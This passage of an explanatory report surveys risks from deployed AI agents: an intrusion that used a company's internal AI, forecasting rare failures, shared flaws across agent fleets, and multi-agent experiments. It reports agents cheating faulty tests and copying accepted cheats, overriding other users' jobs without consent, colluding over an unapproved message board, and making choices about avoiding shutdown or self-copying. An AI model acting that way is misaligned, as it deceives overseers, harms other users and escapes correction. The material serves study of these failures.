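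Ori Segal, the head of the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that only this use of the victim's AI was new. The rest of the attack used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said, though the attackers may still have used one. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and to trick people into giving them access.

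If Segal is right, not all of the $6.34 billion should be counted as harm from AI, because the attackers had been inside Binance's systems for months and might have reached the other computers without the tool. But the case shows that a company's internal AI can help an intruder move from one computer to the next. A better-behaved model might not prevent this, since the intruder's request may look like an engineer's. Narrower permissions would limit the damage however well the model behaved.

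### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first. Axios reported in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (February 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) runs a programme that tells maintainers about flaws privately, so they can fix them before the details become public. The company also used Claude to analyse the data from the espionage campaign, and argues that the abilities that make a model useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence.

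Defenders have some advantages in this search. A developer can examine a program before releasing it, and a flaw is useless to attackers once everyone has installed the fix. If a program has few enough flaws for agents to find nearly all of them, more searching will eventually make it safer, even if attackers search just as hard.

Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as that no input can make it crash with a memory error. These proofs have been slow and difficult to write. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that current models are good enough at mathematical reasoning to automate the hardest parts, which would make verification much faster and cheaper. If developers could then verify far more software, security might no longer depend on fixing each flaw before attackers exploit it. Galois is a formal-methods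 company, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

A proof about a program covers only the code and the property it was written for. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a data-compression program that had a proof of correctness. The test revealed a memory error in the underlying software that ran the program, which the proof did not cover. Proofs about code also would not have stopped the fake recruiter who approached Binance's engineers.

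Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, argues that AI currently favours attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He says an attacking agent gets a clear signal, because an attack either works or fails, and a failure usually does the attacker little harm. Defenders often have no such signal. They also work on live systems, where a bad fix can shut down the business they protect, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon concludes that organisations cannot yet rely on agents for defence.

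This argument is strongest for agents that change running networks. It applies less to agents that look for flaws in unreleased software, where a developer can test a fix and discard it if it fails. Results up to September 2026 were also better than Chismon's argument might suggest. Martin reports that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June, while observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. But attacks may follow later, and successful spying can stay hidden for a long time.

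### When does wider deployment lower the risk?

Wider deployment lowers the risk of misuse if defenders find security flaws before attackers do, install the fixes in time, and don't introduce more flaws with their own agents than they fix. Installing fixes in time is the hardest of these, because a fix protects only the organisations that install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was.

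Suppose that every 30 days, half of the organisations that still lack a fix install it. If attackers need 30 days after publication to exploit the flaw, half of all organisations are still vulnerable by then, and the average organisation is open to attack for 22 days. If agents let attackers exploit it in one day, 98% are still vulnerable and the average rises to 42 days. Organisations would have to install fixes twice as fast to bring the average down to about 21 days. Finding more flaws can therefore make slow organisations less safe. Tech Monitor reported in May 2025 that the NCSC expected the time between disclosure and exploitation to shrink further. The agency also expects attackers to exploit known flaws in outdated technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Owners cannot install fixes for a machine if its manufacturer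 no longer issues them.

Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting who may use their strongest models. OpenAI, for example, first offered GPT-5.5 Cyber only to security professionals, as ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports. Developers can also train a public model to refuse. In tests that try to bypass the safeguards, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can keep trying may still get through, so the company's ability to monitor and close accounts also matters.

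The head start ends when attackers can get a similar model without these controls. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run it, and users can often remove its safeguards. AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

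If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about March and June 2027, but it may take longer. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in AISI's comparison, stalled at around step 11 of 32 on The Last Ones, and AISI warned that the gap it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found that Kimi K3, a newer model, performed significantly below the latest closed models.

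Early access to a restricted model helps only organisations that can act on what it finds. A large bank can get access and has the staff to respond, while a small clinic may have neither. The NCSC warned in May 2025 that this gap would widen over the following two years, leaving slower organisations at greater risk. Attackers can choose their victims, so break-ins could increase even while the average organisation becomes safer. The clinic would gain more from software that updates itself than from its own agent, which someone would also have to secure.

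## Does the total hazard rise in step with the number of agents?

If every new agent does as much work as the existing ones, fails at the same rate and doesn't affect the others, the expected number of incidents rises in proportion to the number of agents. These conditions rarely all hold, because developers fix faults, new users bring new tasks, and agents share models and tools. The total can then rise more slowly or more quickly than the number of agents. The worst case can also become much worse while the average stays the same.

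### Agents that fail independently

Suppose a fault occurs in one task in a million. On average, there will be one incident in a million tasks and two in two million. The chance of at least one incident in the first million is 63%. A developer who tests 10,000 tasks before release has only a 1% chance of seeing the fault, while customers who run 100 million tasks will see it about 100 times.

For the total hazard to fall while use grows, the rate must fall faster than exposure rises. If exposure doubles every three months, the rate has to halve in less than three months, and after a year it must be below a sixteenth of its starting level. Checking whether rates have fallen this fast requires incident data.

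New deployments may also carry different risks from earlier ones. If careful specialists adopt agents first and hurried beginners follow, the average hazard rate can rise even as every existing user's agent improves.

### Forecasting failures that tests miss

Passing a test is weak evidence that a model has no rare failures. A model that fails on 3 queries in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 queries in a test. Over a billion queries, the same model would fail about 3 million times.

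Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from the same tests. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query it nearly always refuses may occasionally get a dangerous answer. The chance of this is the query's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it even if every answer in the test was harmless, and can therefore see that some queries are much more likely than others to get a dangerous answer.

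The method ranks the test queries by elicitation probability and fits a line to the ten highest. The line shows how the worst probability grows with the number of queries, and extending it gives a forecast for a larger deployment. The relationship comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century:

−log p(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

Here p(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, and the test data determine C and k. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the worst of 10,000 would have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst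 of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on the company's own models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. This fell to 72% across all their settings, some of which used only 100 test queries. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a risk estimate, but without the forecast, a test that found no failures would have given no estimate at all. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous, because many tiny chances add up.

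A second experiment comes closer to testing agents. It varied the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, then asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where the test had shown no likely misaligned choice. Choosing an answer is also very different from acting through tools.

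The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that its forecasts can be too low when the test misses a rare kind of query. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion prompts from users will include about a hundred. The forecast is then based only on ordinary prompts. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, and in one case they picked to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low. The failure they measured was mild, a reply that starts with an offensive word, but the same explanation applies to more serious failures. A developer whose users keep inventing new kinds of request should therefore expect such forecasts to be too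 low.

To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the model so that its worst failures do follow the line. Retraining cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and a gentler version cut it by a factor of about 3 on the toxic prompts. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

Other researchers estimate the rate of rare failures by making them more common. In importance sampling, a tester alters the model so that it fails often, then weights each failure by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the altered model fails in 10% of runs, and the original is a million times less likely to produce those failures, the estimated rate is one in ten million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this method to harmful answers, partly because Jones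 and colleagues had mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as an easily computed stand-in. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the method's weakness is that the altered model may miss some of the ways in which the original fails. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unaltered and devote more computation to unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

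OpenAI instead uses one deployment to forecast the next. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted misbehaviour. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's standard tests with difficult prompts.

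However, for GPT-5.4 the simulation did no better than simply forecasting that every rate would stay the same. Its worst estimate was 21 times too low. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adds that the method loses resolution as events become rarer. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations, and a behaviour just below that threshold would still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations. Their main results also leave out Codex. Agents are harder to simulate because a tool's output depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation.

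### One flaw shared by many agents

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of failing this year. If the failures are independent, as assumed so far, about 10 agents will fail, give or take 3. If the failures all come from one shared flaw, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 agents fail and a 99% chance that none do.

| Of 1,000 agents | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that fail | 10 | 10 |
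| Standard deviation | 3 | 99 |
| Chance that none fails | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that all fail | Practically zero | 1% |
| Average number that fail in the worst 5% of years | 17 | 200 |

The average is the same in both cases, but a small support team that can deal with ten failures spread over a year would be overwhelmed by a thousand on one morning. A good safety record is also much weaker evidence of safety when agents share a flaw. The agents in the right-hand column have a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure, yet they would be as dangerous at the end of that period as at the start.

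The difference grows as agents are added. If 10,000 agents fail independently, an average of about 121 fail in the worst 5% of years, so the share that fails drops from 1.7% to 1.2%. If they have a shared flaw, the average is 2,000 and the share stays at 20%. Most real populations are somewhere in between, because agents that run on the same model still differ in their tools, instructions and tasks.

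### A banking model of agent populations

Bank regulators have dealt with shared failure for decades, since many borrowers can default in the same recession. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the regulators' methods to AI agents. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but the views are their own and they call the work preliminary. They chose all their numbers to illustrate the mathematics, not from data. The most important quantity is also the hardest to estimate, because an institution may have seen only one failure across all its agents in its history, or none.

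Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan as the probability of default, times the share of the money lost in a default, times the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee's version for a single agent is

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

The probability builds up over the steps of an action chain in the way described earlier. Severity is the size of the harm times the share that is not reversed, which depends on the chances of detecting the harm in time and then repairing it. Reach is how many accounts, records or systems the action can affect. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of a harmful action per task, and the action does $100 of damage to each account in reach. If its owner detects 80% of such actions in time and can repair 75% of those, the expected damage falls by 60%, to $40 per account. With 50 accounts in reach, the expected harm is 0.02 × $40 × 50,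 or $40 per task.

Multiplying averages like this can badly understate the harm, because an attack makes all three factors worse at once. It pushes the agent towards harmful actions, hides those actions from detection, and extends the agent's permissions. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of 500,000 episodes, multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per episode, but the true figure was $1,775. Attacks occurred in only 3% of episodes but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%.

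For a population of agents, they split each agent's harm into a part of its own and a part that comes from a shock to all agents, such as a faulty update to a shared model. As the population grows, the individual parts average out and the shared part remains. They measure the danger by the average harm in the worst cases, a quantity known as expected shortfall. If the shock has probability p and costs each agent M, each agent's own harm averages μ, and the worst cases are a fraction w of the total (with p no larger than w), then the expected shortfall per agent approaches a floor:

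floor = M × p/w + μ

With M = 1, p = 3%, w = 5% and μ = 0.15, the floor is 0.75, about four times the expected harm of 0.18. The floor is an average per agent that adding agents neither lowers nor raises, so the total loss in the worst cases grows in proportion to the number of agents. In a separate simulation of 256 agents, covering 99% of outcomes took $153 per agent if the agents were independent and $782 if they shared a model.

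A compromise can also pass from one agent to another, for example through a shared password. How far it spreads depends on the branching ratio, the number of other agents each agent is linked to times the chance that the compromise crosses a link. If each agent has 8 links and the compromise crosses 10% of them, the ratio is 0.8. One compromised agent then leads to about five in all (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on), whether the population is a thousand or a million. If the compromise crosses 20% of links, the ratio is 1.6, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches 64% of the population. The threshold is a ratio of exactly 1 when links are random, and would shift somewhat in a real network. Models of agents that copy themselves have a similar threshold.

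Above this threshold, the total can rise faster than the number of agents. If the number of agents doubles, outbreaks have twice as many places to start, and each large outbreak reaches twice as many agents. The expected number of compromised agents therefore roughly quadruples, as long as outbreaks are too rare to overlap. Using different models can lower the ratio, since an exploit written for one may fail on another. Dividing the agents into isolated groups limits how far each outbreak can spread. At a ratio of 2, an outbreak reaches 80% of an undivided population but only 20% of one split into four groups, though an attacker who breaks into all four groups separately would still reach 80%.

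Nagaraj and Lee's strongest claim is that only prevention works against irreversible harm, meaning that the agent must be made unable to take the action. For example, large transfers could go through a separate system that the agent can't use. In their example, a catastrophic transfer occurs in about 0.59% of episodes and costs at least $50,000. The average loss over the worst 1% of episodes is therefore at least $29,700, however much the institution spends on review, while the most the institution is willing to accept is $2,500.

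This conclusion assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if a reviewer can block some of these actions, the claim weakens in proportion. In their simulation, which includes transfers well above $50,000, the average loss over the worst 1% was about $148,000, so review would have to block more than 98% of catastrophic transfers to bring that average below $2,500. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment blocked 89% of dangerous commands. On these numbers, prevention is still necessary because review isn't good enough yet, but that could change. The distinction between prevention and review is also unclear in practice. Nagaraj and Lee count mandatory sign-off by a clinician as prevention, although a clinician who approves nearly everything would stop few harmful actions.

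### The case that the count matters

If failure rates and severity stay the same, more agent activity means more harm, and some failures will appear only at large scale. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly predicts that events almost impossible to observe in testing will become noticeable once the public uses a model.

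A fixed capacity for oversight strengthens the argument. Suppose a team can investigate 100 alerts a day and each agent raises two a day. With 50 agents, the team investigates every alert. With 100 agents, it misses 100 alerts a day, and with 200 it misses 300, so doubling the number of agents from 100 to 200 triples the number of missed alerts. Nagaraj and Lee drop the usual assumption that risk scales in proportion to size partly for this reason.

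The main difficulty with this position is that agents often replace people, who also make mistakes. Suppose clerks send one payment in 500 to the wrong account and agents send one in 1,000. Moving 10,000 payments from clerks to agents adds 10 errors by agents and removes 20 by clerks, so total harm falls even though harm from agents rises. The argument is therefore stronger for harms that people could not have caused at the same scale, such as a thousand simultaneous failures from one bad update. A cap on the number of agents might not help, since an owner limited to ten can give each of them more tasks and wider permissions. The agents would then do the same amount of work in total, and each failure could do more damage.

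### The case that the most capable system matters more

Bengio and colleagues, among others, worry mainly about future agents that are more capable than people. If no existing agent can do a particular kind of damage, running more of them may make no difference. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, but its successor succeeded. For an attack like that, one copy of the stronger model could be more dangerous than a thousand copies of the weaker one.

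Rare catastrophes can also outweigh many small accidents. If agents misdirect 10,000 payments of $500, the loss is $5 million. A 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster has an expected cost of $100 million, twenty times as much. Someone who believes that only the most capable systems could cause such a disaster has good reason to watch those systems more closely than the number of agents doing routine tasks.

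However, a disaster may not require an exceptionally capable system. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) argues that the effect of AI on the financial system depends on how agents are built, connected and governed as well as on how intelligent their models are. Nagaraj and Lee's loss floor depends on how likely a shared shock is and how much each agent loses in it, and has no term for capability. A mediocre model that handles payments for a thousand banks could therefore do more damage than a far more capable one in a laboratory. Capability and the number of agents are also hard to separate after a release, because every customer can run a copy of the strongest model. The argument for watching the most capable system is strongest before release, and for harms that one successful attempt can cause.

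### The case for gradual deployment

Supporters of gradual deployment accept that agents have undiscovered faults and argue that the best time to find them is while few agents are in use. Suppose an agent has one fault that strikes once in 1,000 tasks, another once in 10,000, another once in 100,000, and so on. If the developer never fixes anything, 10 million tasks will cause about 11,000 incidents. If the developer fixes each fault after it has struck ten times, the same tasks will cause about 41. Each tenfold increase in use then adds only about ten incidents, so the rate per task falls almost as fast as use grows.

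Staged deployment also limits shared failures. If a company gives a new model to 50 of its 1,000 agents first, a flaw that shows up immediately stops 50 agents instead of all 1,000. Nagaraj and Lee treat this as a way to lower the loss floor, because fewer agents are exposed to the same shock. Early use also provides data for the forecasts described above. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company now uses the simulation in its pre-release safety review. Jones and colleagues suggest using their method during deployment too, to estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

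The arithmetic depends on finding each fault, fixing it without introducing new ones, and surviving its first ten occurrences. If an agent occasionally destroys a company's only copy of its records, each occurrence is a disaster for that company. A small first stage can also miss rare faults. A stage of a million tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 10 million tasks. A new model may also bring new faults before the developer has fixed the old ones.

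Attackers pose a harder problem, because they can wait. Suppose it costs $1 million to develop an attack on a widely used agent, and the attacker gains $100 from each copy. The attack is profitable only if there are more than 10,000 copies. A first stage with 5,000 agents would therefore look safe despite the flaw, but at a million agents the same attack would bring in $100 million. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that when the gain grows with the population and the cost doesn't, the loss floor rises with the number of agents. A developer could find some of these flaws earlier by paying outsiders to attack the first stage, since the payment would make up for the small gain from attacking so few agents.

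## Do agents that interact create risks that single agents do not?

Developers mostly train and test a model as a single agent with a single user. These tests leave out how agents in a group respond to what the others write and do, so a group can do harm even if every member would pass on its own.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides failures among interacting agents into three types according to the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals damage each other's work. In collusion, agents cooperate where people rely on them to compete or to check each other.

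Copies of one model tend to coordinate badly because they often make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups running on OpenAI's Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average when all nine agents had the same number in their prompts, and 7.25 when each had a different number. Across all groups, the share of agents choosing the most popular option hardly changed, so the different numbers seem to have helped by making agents in the same group choose differently.

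*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes a conflict in which several researchers' agents shared one overnight computing budget. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually completed work of greater total value than runs without it, but at the expense of researchers who had not agreed to the trade.

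Agents can collude without communicating. Suppose two petrol stations each use an agent to maximise profit, and each agent learns that the other matches every price cut at once. Neither gains by cutting, so both keep prices high and drivers pay more. Agents can also collude by communicating, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face case when they used a message board that nobody had approved.

Some of these failures cannot occur at all with a single agent, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out. Hammond and colleagues list seven factors behind them:

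- Agents know different things.
- A small change in who is connected to whom can alter the behaviour of the whole group.
- Competition can favour the more aggressive agents.
- Feedback loops can run away, as in the earlier example of two shops' pricing agents.
- Agents may be unable to make promises that others can trust.
- A group can acquire abilities or goals that no member has.
- Attackers gain new openings.

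### How cheating spreads

Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments to test whether agents pick it up from each other. The experiments' total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once for every round it worked, so there were closer to 12,000 separate agents. About 80% of the total ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

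Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write special code for the tests, and any agent that could not finish had to stop and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that test's input.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, where each could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic label marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

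In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, although they had nothing to read yet and so no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members without it cheated in 4 of 68, so the sentence explains the first cheats better than being in a team does.

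An accepted cheat may spread because agents take the label as permission, or because the code shows them a method that passes where every honest attempt fails. The evidence supports both explanations. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was labeled "accepted". But when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code still cheated.

Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. In the team chat, an honest agent named the faulty test and repeated the rule. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on their next problem (70% compared with 32%). Most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, much as a fresh start reduced errors in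 Zhao's chains of arithmetic.

Vaid's largest experiment used networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the remaining agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. When they did post warnings, the share was 12% at the end. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

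This last comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because Vaid assigned only the first cheating neighbour at random. Cheating also depended on the problem. On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, even though each network again had a planted cheater.

The model also makes a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

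### When nobody is responsible for the whole

A team can also become less safe without any agent setting a bad example. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000.

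No solution could meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the minimum for the safety goal, brings the average cost to $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from its results on a different task.

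Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Programmers stayed within their own modules, so teams tested the finished software less often, noticed fewer dangerous results, and were less likely to fix those they noticed. In a statistical analysis across models, the gap between single agents and teams fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing.

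For that analysis, another Claude model read the transcripts and labelled these behaviours, with access to each run's final result. The researchers told it to quote evidence for every label, but hindsight could have made the explanation look stronger than it was. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

The experiments with remedies are better evidence, because the researchers changed the teams directly. Group chat and mutual review were unreliable, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average. Adding a safety document written by the manager brought the gain to 32 points, which put the team above the single agent. The document alone raised the score by 15 points but had little effect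 on testing, so it probably worked by making each programmer more cautious.

### One agent per user, or one for everyone?

The agents in these teams worked towards a common goal, but people increasingly send their own agents into shared calendars, budgets and code. Paliskara and colleagues tested such situations in 77 scenarios, usually running each one 20 times. They compared a coordinator, a single agent acting for all the users, with a team in which each user had their own agent. They tested the team both with and without messages between the agents.

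On the shared computing budget, Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible value, and the Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64%. Without messages, the teams achieved 7%. Many agents never acted, and others used tokens on jobs they did not finish.

In another scenario, assistants placed a group food order or booked a trip, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. The teams sent the request to the agent placing the order in 94 to 99% of completed runs. But that agent had the message in its working text in only 47 to 67% of them, because it often placed the order before the message arrived.

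Which fix worked depended on the cause of the failure. Allowing only one lead agent to place the order helped no more than rerunning the failed cases. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages worked much better, and fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. On the computing budget, by contrast, a lead agent told to rank jobs by value made Claude teams better than the coordinator with four or eight users.

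Clear instructions sometimes removed the need for a lead. In a fourth environment, four programmers' agents competed to get their code into a release before a deadline. Opus 5 teams reached 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for the coordinator. Once every agent knew the release manager's order of priority, the teams reached about 97%, with or without a lead.

### Group size, links or rules?

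Adding an agent to a group usually adds links between agents and may change how the group divides its work. An experiment can show which of these three factors causes harm only if it varies one and holds the others constant. The experiments differed in how fully they did this.

| What varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Vaid: teams of 7 or 256, with no earlier work to read | 0 of 155 and 2 of 159 agents cheated |
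| Group size | Paliskara and colleagues: 4 or 16 Sonnet 5 agents sharing a budget | 66% and 10% of agents ever acted |
| Links | Vaid: six neighbours each, in tight clusters or scattered at random | 26% and 34% of agents cheated |
| Links | Paliskara and colleagues: Opus 5 agents booking urgent patients, without or with direct messages | 81% and 70% success |
| Rules | Vaid: a cheat labelled accepted, without or with a note that an audit had reversed this | 96% and 68% of agents cheated |
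| Rules | Paliskara and colleagues: the same clinic, without or with three booking instructions | 71% and 95% success |

Team size alone had almost no effect on cheating when agents had nothing to copy. It seemed to matter more for the shared budget, where agents in larger teams had more reason to leave the decisions to others. However, Paliskara and colleagues used different scenarios for different team sizes, so some of the drop in the shared-budget results may come from differences between the scenarios.

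The effect of linking agents depended on what the agents shared. Messages helped the agents that shared a budget, but they made Opus 5 do worse in the clinic, where shared patient notes already contained much of the information. Results for Vaid's two network shapes differed by only 8 points, and the study had little power to detect a difference of that size. Every agent in those networks had six neighbours, so the results cannot show where a contagion threshold like Nagaraj and Lee's would lie.

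Changes to the rules had the most consistent effects, and they can determine whether larger teams cheat more. Suppose each agent has a 7% chance of cheating unprompted, the rate among Vaid's lone agents. The chance that at least one agent cheats is then 25% in a team of 4 and 69% in a team of 16. If the system accepts the cheat and shows it to everyone, 94% of agents copy it, while 4% cheat if they see only honest work. On average, about 27% of agents in the small team and 66% in the large one would then cheat in the next round. If the system caught the first cheat and never showed it, the rate would stay near 4% in both teams.

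Vaid makes a similar recommendation, to accept code only after it passes hidden tests. The experiments did not test this, or whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops the spread. They did show that additional honest agents can help. In one set of teams with a single cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one, and 2 when there were two.

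### From laboratory tasks to real use

All three sets of experiments had a built-in dilemma. Vaid's problems contained a test that no honest agent could pass, Srinivasan and colleagues set incompatible goals, and the resources in Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios always ran short. Many ordinary tasks have no such conflict, so the percentages are poor estimates of how often agent teams go wrong in practice.

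The mechanisms are more likely than the percentages to carry over to real use. Programmers' agents already share code and rely on automatic tests, some of which are faulty. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that Claude Code alone would write over 20% of public code contributions on GitHub by the end of 2026. A company that divides a project among agents must also decide who tests the whole project.

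Real deployments may be safer than the experiments in some respects, because people review important work and many systems keep some tests hidden, but more dangerous in others, because agents run for longer, face attackers and can take irreversible actions. We can also learn little from the experiments about groups that mix models from different developers. Larger and longer trials take a lot of compute. A single pass through 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios with Opus 5 teams processes about 3.4 billion tokens.

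The single coordinator is also more useful as a benchmark than as a general solution. Two competing firms will not hand their budgets to the same agent, and patients may not want a stranger's assistant to read their medical details. A coordinator would concentrate risk, since one error could affect every user at once. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the target, but a hospital might reasonably choose a different balance.

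People may still have good reason to use several agents instead of one. Paliskara and colleagues note that OpenAI obtained its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics, using many agents working together. They also cite Shen and colleagues, who found that simulated firms staffed by teams of agents were more effective than single agents but less aligned.

### How experts rank the risk

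Experts surveyed between September and November 2025 did not place multi-agent risks among the most severe dangers from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study recruited 272 experts, and 214 completed all three rounds.

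The experts considered 24 risks over five years. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). Multi-agent risks were not among the five with the highest average severity, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were also outside the top five when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most.

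On average, the panel gave every one of the 24 risks, including those it ranked lower, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even assuming that governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. These estimates are the opinions of specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other experts and have no proven record as forecasters. The estimates also predate the Hugging Face break-in and the experiments described above.

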